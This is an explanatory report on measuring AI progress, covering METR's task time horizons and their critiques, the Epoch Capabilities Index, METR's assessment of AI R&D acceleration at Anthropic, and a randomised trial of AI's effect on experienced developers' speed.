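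Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a vertical axis where every doubling takes up the same distance, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. No earlier step uses the release dates, and METR fits each model's success curve separately, so it observed the exponential trend rather than assuming it. The logarithm in the success curve describes how one model's results vary with task length and doesn't force successive models onto a line. If each new model had added half an hour to the last one's horizon, the same method would have produced a curve that flattened. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, do not dispute the exponential growth.

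### The estimates and their doubling time

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months from models released between 2019 and early 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded estimates for most of the models below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
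|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is one doubling every 4.7 months.

The doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the models. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The next table gives the doubling time and implied annual growth for each suite.

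| Models released | Original suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The first row is a weak test of the new suite because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. Most of the difference in the second row comes from the change of tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two columns cover slightly different sets of models, and it also switched to new testing software. But the horizons barely differed when it ran the new tasks on both the old and new software. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new.

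The trend steepened on the new suite because the estimates for old models fell while those for recent models rose. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Over the 32 months between the two models, the horizon grew 54-fold (5.7 doublings) on the old suite and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it has no strict rule for choosing them.

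METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite because the doubling time is about a fifth shorter. The same change amounts to 26% more doublings per year and raises the yearly growth factor by half, from 4.6 to 6.9. The starting date matters even more than the suite, because the doubling time on the new tasks falls from 196 days to 89 as older models are excluded.

### The ceiling of the task suite

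METR can estimate an agent's time horizon only if the agent fails a fair number of long tasks, because otherwise the data don't show where its success rate drops below 50%. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit. METR's interval for its 50% horizon initially ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The horizon estimate was more than double Claude Opus 4.5's, released two and a half months earlier. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her low estimate. By March she thought her forecasts for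 software engineering were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the uncertainty about this one model equals almost a year of progress.

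METR's chart also omits some leading models. Its staff usually need at least one or two weeks to test a model, and METR's most recent list of omitted models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

METR published its next set of results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. That is about 21 days shorter than January's doubling time of 131 days, but the tasks changed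 in between, and the January revision alone had shortened the doubling time by more than that.

### How much the analysis matters

As agents approach the ceiling, the estimates depend more on how METR analyses the results. In March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves that had made every fitted curve too shallow. This correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested which other reasonable choices would change the results. The next table shows the effects of some of these choices for Claude Opus 4.6, the model nearest the ceiling at the time. The three figures marked "about" are calculated from METR's percentages.

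| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8.4 hours | about 96 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 51 minutes |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with that correction | 5.3 hours | 61 minutes |

The second row is notable because using a single steepness for all models gave the best predictions on tasks that METR had held back from the fit. METR's standard curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task. Agents do sometimes fail them, and even a few failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Passing more short tasks can therefore lower the headline 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its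 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

The third row shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and most models have about the same horizon without those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when they were removed, almost entirely because it had done well on a handful of public machine-learning problems from a collection called RE-Bench. It succeeded every time on one of them, where Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is noise due to the suite's small size. An earlier essay, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because the original suite had few tasks in some ranges of length and many of those were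 such contests.

The fourth row deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many on which the tester was unusually slow or the expert guessed too high, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Because METR cannot remove this noise, it added more in steps, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated that trend back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

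All the figures in the table lie within METR's published interval for the model, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. Their effect on the trend is also modest. Cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 7.6 removes about two-thirds of a doubling, or 12 weeks of progress at METR's rate. That difference is important when judging whether an agent can be left with a full day's work, but it matters little when estimating when horizons will reach a month.

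The 80% horizon can shift even when the 50% horizon hardly changes. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, and concluded that the new model was better mainly on longer tasks. After METR changed the task suite and corrected the fit, the 50% horizon was almost unchanged, but the 80% horizon had risen to 49 minutes.

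### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian examined whether these steps represent equal gains in ability, using METR's results for 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to bend, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took a person 20 minutes was typically not much harder for the models than one that took 4. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

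This can distort a trend. Suppose, for example, that models gain one unit of ability every four months. Each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit in total. The horizon then goes from 1 minute to 2 in four months, from 2 minutes to 30 in the next two months, and from 30 minutes to an hour in the four months after that. It grows 15-fold in the middle two months, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

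To check their method, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The two versions they tested were both more accurate, on all 12 measures, than the logistic fit that gives every model the same steepness. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch gives no reason to doubt the recent estimates in particular.

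Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. They suggest that METR's method may have been measuring this kind of ability. If so, the straight line would mean that models have gained ability at a steady rate, on a scale whose spacing comes from the statistical model. That scale has no true zero, so steady progress on it can't be described as ability doubling.

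A longer horizon also means little unless human time predicts reasonably well how difficult a task is for AI. It does on METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it predicted difficulty poorly for questions about videos, and a separate study that found the same for a broad range of paid work. They also warn that the relation may not stay linear for tasks longer than those in the suite. If 300-hour tasks turned out to be little harder for AI than 30-hour tasks, a small improvement could multiply the horizon by ten. If difficulty instead rose more steeply for these longer tasks, steady improvement would look like a slowdown.

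### Unrealistic tasks, few testers and a 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger the public. His first complaint is that the tasks are contrived. METR itself had listed several ways they differ from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgment. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry heavy penalties for mistakes.

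METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also says its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work.

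These concessions establish that models' horizons are shorter on messy work, but not whether they grow more slowly. If messiness made every model's horizon ten times shorter, the horizon for messy work would rise as fast as the published one but run about 14 months behind it, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at METR's rate. If the penalty grew as models improved, progress on messy work would be slower. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths, but those comparisons also relied largely on tasks with clear answers.

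The November update tested work that calls for more judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results show a gap at one moment, and METR would have to repeat the tests with later models to find out whether it is closing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours inside the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart increasingly overestimate what AI achieves in real work.

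Witkin also complains that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and he thinks METR has been less open about this than about its tasks. METR replies that it hires skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that its human times are probably too long, because the testers have little context for each task. These professionals are hardly typical programmers, but METR has answered the suggestion that it compared the agents with weak ones.

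If the testers were equally slow on every task, the error would not affect the doubling time, because halving every human time would halve every horizon and leave the slope of the line unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR ignores failed attempts when it averages human times, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which counts against METR's view that its times are too long.

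METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, which could still change the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Suppose the human times were right for one-minute tasks, but a typical tester would need 32 hours for tasks recorded as taking 16. Growth from 1 minute to 16 hours is recorded as 9.9 doublings, but by the typical tester's times it would be 10.9, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one.

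The third complaint, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares, is that a 50% success rate is too low a threshold. Witkin grants that time horizons at 80% success have risen at a similar rate, and METR expects the same at stricter thresholds. The choice of threshold therefore affects estimates of what an agent can do today much more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

The 80% horizon may also be more informative for the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at the edge of what METR could measure, while its 80% horizon of about three hours was well within the task suite's range. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to the choice of fitted curve. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

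## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy for the best models, as METR's was becoming in 2026. A capability index postpones this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one number for each model. When models all score near the top on one benchmark, their scores on harder ones still differ. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks.

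### Placing models and tests on one scale

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Item-response theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its formula is

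score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, *σ*, turns any number *x* into 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The log-odds of the score are simply *α*(*C* − *D*), a straight line.

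Two benchmarks can share a scale if at least one model has taken both. In this invented example, only model Q has:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, P's capability is 0 and Q's is 2, the log-odds of their scores. Q's score on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so if that test's slope is also 1, its difficulty is 3. That makes R's capability 4, because R's score on the hard test has log-odds of 1. P and R have no test in common, but the formula puts R four units ahead of P and predicts that R would score 98% on the easy test.

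That result depends on the assumed slope of the hard test. With a slope of 2, Q's score implies that the hard test has a difficulty of 2.5, and R's score then implies a capability of 3, so progress slows from 2 units to 1 instead of holding steady. Determining which slope is right requires a second model's scores on both tests. For example, a model that scored 73% on the easy test should score 12% on the hard test if the slope is 1, and 5% if it is 2.

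Real data contain many such overlaps, with large gaps between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. It then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so it did not build in any trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, starts instead from ten anchor benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and still distinguish between recent models.

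The ECI method uses each benchmark's average score, whereas item-response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight, even though the models had not changed.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Anthropic's Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general index scores predict, and worse on mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. Closing such a gap can look like a general acceleration. Suppose an index weights software and mathematics equally, and a developer gains 10 points a year in software but 6 points in mathematics one year and 16 the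 next. The index rises by 8 points in the first year and 13 in the second. Its annual gain grows by over 60%, even though software improved at the same rate in both years.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, are based on the same mathematics, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. The chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference between the two ratings. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Like Bradley-Terry ratings, Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they measure performance only in the kind of contest that produced them. Rating language models this way usually requires asking many people which of two answers they prefer, whereas an index like the ECI can reuse published test scores.

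### What a point is worth

The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, because the formula makes the same predictions if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius temperatures, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

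Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 that scored 8% on FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 that scored 19%. GPT-5 mini's odds of success were 2.7 times as high, with an ECI about three points higher. If both results lie on the fitted curve, another three points should multiply the odds by 2.7 again and raise the score to about 39%.

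Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability only if the logistic curve is the right one. If models released in successive years score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 places each model one unit above the last. The lopsided Gompertz curve, which Fogelson and colleagues derived from training loss, gives gains of 0.79, 0.90 and 0.96, so the same scores show progress speeding up by about a fifth. Researchers can check how well a curve fits, but curves that space the models differently may fit sparse data about equally well. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that researchers can use AI test results to test the conditions for a scale with equal steps, and lists freedom in choosing the curve among the caveats.

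Converting the index into the length of tasks gives its points a more familiar meaning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with capability. The fitted formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

This gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's estimates. The index explained 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

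One doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units (ln 2/3.69), or about five points on the ECI's public scale (4.5 to 5.5, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses for the conversion). METR's 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace, so five points per doubling is a reasonable rule of thumb for the 80% horizon too.

A steady rise in the index can therefore correspond to an exponential rise in task length. If a model's 80% horizon is 4 minutes and its successors gain 15 points a year, their horizons will be 32 minutes after one year and over 4 hours after two. The best models in the paper gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually.

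The rule of thumb would fail wherever the two scales are spaced differently. It would equate an increase from 2 to 30 minutes with almost 20 ECI points, although METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI over that range. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to an outside unit such as human time, but this also makes it harder to interpret.

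### Comparing one slope with another

Claims of acceleration usually rely on a slope ratio, the rate of gain in a later period divided by the rate in an earlier one. If the index *C* rises at rate *r*₁ in the earlier period and *r*₂ in the later one, the slope ratio is *r*₂/*r*₁.

If *C* becomes *aC* + *b*, with *a* positive, both rates are multiplied by *a*, so the ratio is still *r*₂/*r*₁.

If *C* becomes *f*(*C*), the ratio becomes (*r*₂/*r*₁) × *f*′(*C*₂)/*f*′(*C*₁), which a suitably bent *f* can make any positive number.

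Here *f*′ is the slope of the new scale against the old one, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the index levels in the two periods. An index that rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next has a slope ratio of 2. Multiplying every score by 3 and subtracting 50 gives 250, 280 and 340, and the ratio is still 2. But if a point above 110 represents only half as much improvement as a point below it, the corrected scores are 100, 110 and 120, and the acceleration disappears. If the original scores are instead converted into task lengths, starting at one hour and doubling every five points, they become 1, 4 and 64 hours. The yearly gain then grows 20-fold, from 3 hours to 60, while the number of doublings per year only rises from 2 to 4.

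Analysts also have to decide when the later period begins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a program to choose the best breakpoint, which was April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. In tests on simulated data, the same procedure usually detected a real doubling of the rate within two or three months when all developers sped up and the noise was moderate. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If someone initially put the chance of a real acceleration at one in five, detecting one should raise their estimate to only about 40%, even if the procedure never missed a real one.

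Other analyses support an acceleration in 2024, but their estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI, beginning in April, and by 40% on METR's time horizon, beginning in October. The two estimates would match if the ECI were a linear function of the logarithm of the time horizon and both series covered the same models and dates. The different dates may explain part of the gap, and nonlinearity in either scale could explain the rest. Epoch AI also tested whether straight or bent trend lines better predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. The acceleration seems to be due to reasoning models.

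### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones (hugobowne, *Epoch AI*). Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with ECI scores.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest public evidence is that Anthropic's models had gained points on the AECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as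 Fast* (2026) gives METR's results under other assumptions, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the earlier figure from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate | Ratio of later rate to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
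| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |

The range across analyses is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Anthropic's progress in one year would have taken 13 months at the earlier pace if the ratio is 1.1, and 35 months if it is 2.9. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the ECI's earlier acceleration began. A new doubling would therefore double the faster pace that reasoning models brought, unless Anthropic missed part of that first acceleration.

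Time horizons give a rough check on these estimates. If each doubling of the horizon still corresponded to the same number of index points, the 1.9-fold faster growth estimated for Anthropic would shorten the doubling time from 131 days to 69. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers would shorten it to 94. In an update later in November, METR reported about 110 days, which is closer to the figure for all developers. This doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic, because METR's figure is for leading models in general and uses revised tasks.

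Including unreleased models raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 12 points a year, and its released models then gain 17 points in ten months, which is 1.7 times the old rate. If an internal model finished two months later scores another 6 points higher, the gain is 23 points in a year, or 1.9 times the old rate.

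Such a comparison needs the same kind of date for old and new models. If the older models are dated by release and the newest by the end of its training, three months before release, the new rate is too high. Using the newest model's release date would spread the 23 points over 15 months and lower the ratio to 1.5.

The internal models also bear on whether Anthropic's progress has really become faster or merely jumped once. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single leap on an otherwise unchanged trend, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the internal models make that reading hard to sustain. The arithmetic supports the point. A single jump of 6 points on a trend of 12 a year gives a ratio of 1.5 after one year, 1.25 after two and 1.17 after three. A lasting change of pace keeps the ratio up as later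 models arrive. The leap was not equally visible everywhere, either. On a Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend in log-odds predicted, according to pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment from the companies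 it assesses, though it does accept free use of their models. The fact that METR and Anthropic reached similar conclusions is useful evidence, but both interpreted the same private data, and METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows that a precise threshold means little when the data are this uncertain. The public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. An estimate with an interval as wide as the AECI's can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers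 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Catching up, spending and AI's own contribution

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, which may mean that Anthropic started from an unusually low rate. If recent growth is 23 points a year, a baseline of 12 gives a ratio of 1.9 and a baseline of 16 gives 1.4. A company that had fallen behind could also gain quickly for a while by adopting methods its rivals already used. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may understate its models' abilities, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, which would make the combined series a poor measure of Anthropic's real progress.

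The industry's best score can start rising faster even if no developer speeds up. If the leader has 140 points and gains 12 a year, while a rival has 130 and gains 20, the rival catches up after 15 months. The best score then rises by 20 points a year instead of 12. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following one company.

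Todd also points out that more revenue means more money for computing power. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have grown a great deal, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it raises capability at a steady rate, and the factor has to increase for compute to speed up progress.

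*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms and data supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year across the industry. That leaves 0.25 for training compute, which grew about 4.4-fold a year. For compute alone to double the total to 1.1 units, it would have to supply 0.8, which would take growth of more than 100-fold a year. The relation between compute and capability is very uncertain, but no plausible value makes training compute an easy explanation. Higher spending could still be an explanation, because money also pays for experiments, data and staff.

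METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

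The 80% matters because Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, while METR's ratio compares it with past progress. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Current progress is then 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is below the threshold. If the rate has tripled, progress without AI would be 1.4 times the old rate, and current progress is 2.1 times as fast as that, which is above the threshold. AI may also have sped up research during the baseline period, in which case both 1.7 and 2.1 are too low. Thezvi quotes METR's Cotra, who judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

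The index could overstate or understate progress. It concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving faster on these than on other work. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks also tend to be too high because few models have done well on them yet, so a model that suddenly does well may get too much credit until more results come in. But uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, includes METR's warning that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

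## Usefulness judged by users

Benchmarks, time horizons and capability indexes measure how AI models perform on tasks that researchers set. Researchers can also ask people how much they benefit from a model, time them as they work with it, or track what they use and pay for. These methods measure different things, all called usefulness, and only some can show a rate of growth.

| Measure | Example of a result | Scale | What a trend can show |
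|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of an answer | 7 out of 9 | Ordinal, with a top score | Whether answers got better |
| Preference between two answers | The new model wins 64% of votes | Interval, once converted to a rating such as Elo | Whether progress sped up or slowed down |
| Self-reported time saved | "I work twice as fast" | Ratio, if people can judge it | Growth in what people believe |
| Measured time saved | Tasks take 18% less time | Ratio | Growth in speed on those tasks |
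| Use and payment | 3.5 times as many requests | Ratio | Growth in use or spending |

Because ratings are only ordinal, researchers often report the share of answers that reach a certain rating instead, which is a bounded metric.

Elo ratings based on votes between two answers have no upper limit, but the size of a new model's lead depends heavily on the questions. If 80 of 100 questions are so easy that the votes split evenly, and the new model wins 90% of the votes on the other 20, it wins 58% overall, a lead of 56 Elo points. On the 20 harder questions alone, its lead would be 382 points. Once voters can no longer tell which answer is better, their votes split evenly and the rating stops rising, even if an expert could still see a large difference.

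Time savings can be expressed as a ratio in two ways, as the percentage of time saved, which cannot exceed 100%, or as a speedup, which has no upper limit. If AI cuts a 10-hour job to 5 hours, then 2.5, then 1.25, it saves 50%, 75% and then 87.5% of the time, which looks like levelling off. Over the same period, the worker becomes 2, 4 and then 8 times as fast, which is exponential growth.

### A randomised trial with experienced developers

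The best-known measurement of time saved is METR's trial with 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent responding to other programmers'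 reviews. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one piece of work into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' advance time estimates.

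| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have thought the task would have taken 149 minutes without it.

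The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The screen recordings suggest another reason for their mistake. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may well mistake saved effort for saved time. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Rush about the gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured. Rush said the study did not fully explain it, and added that time is only one aspect of productivity and that there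 is no "one right metric".

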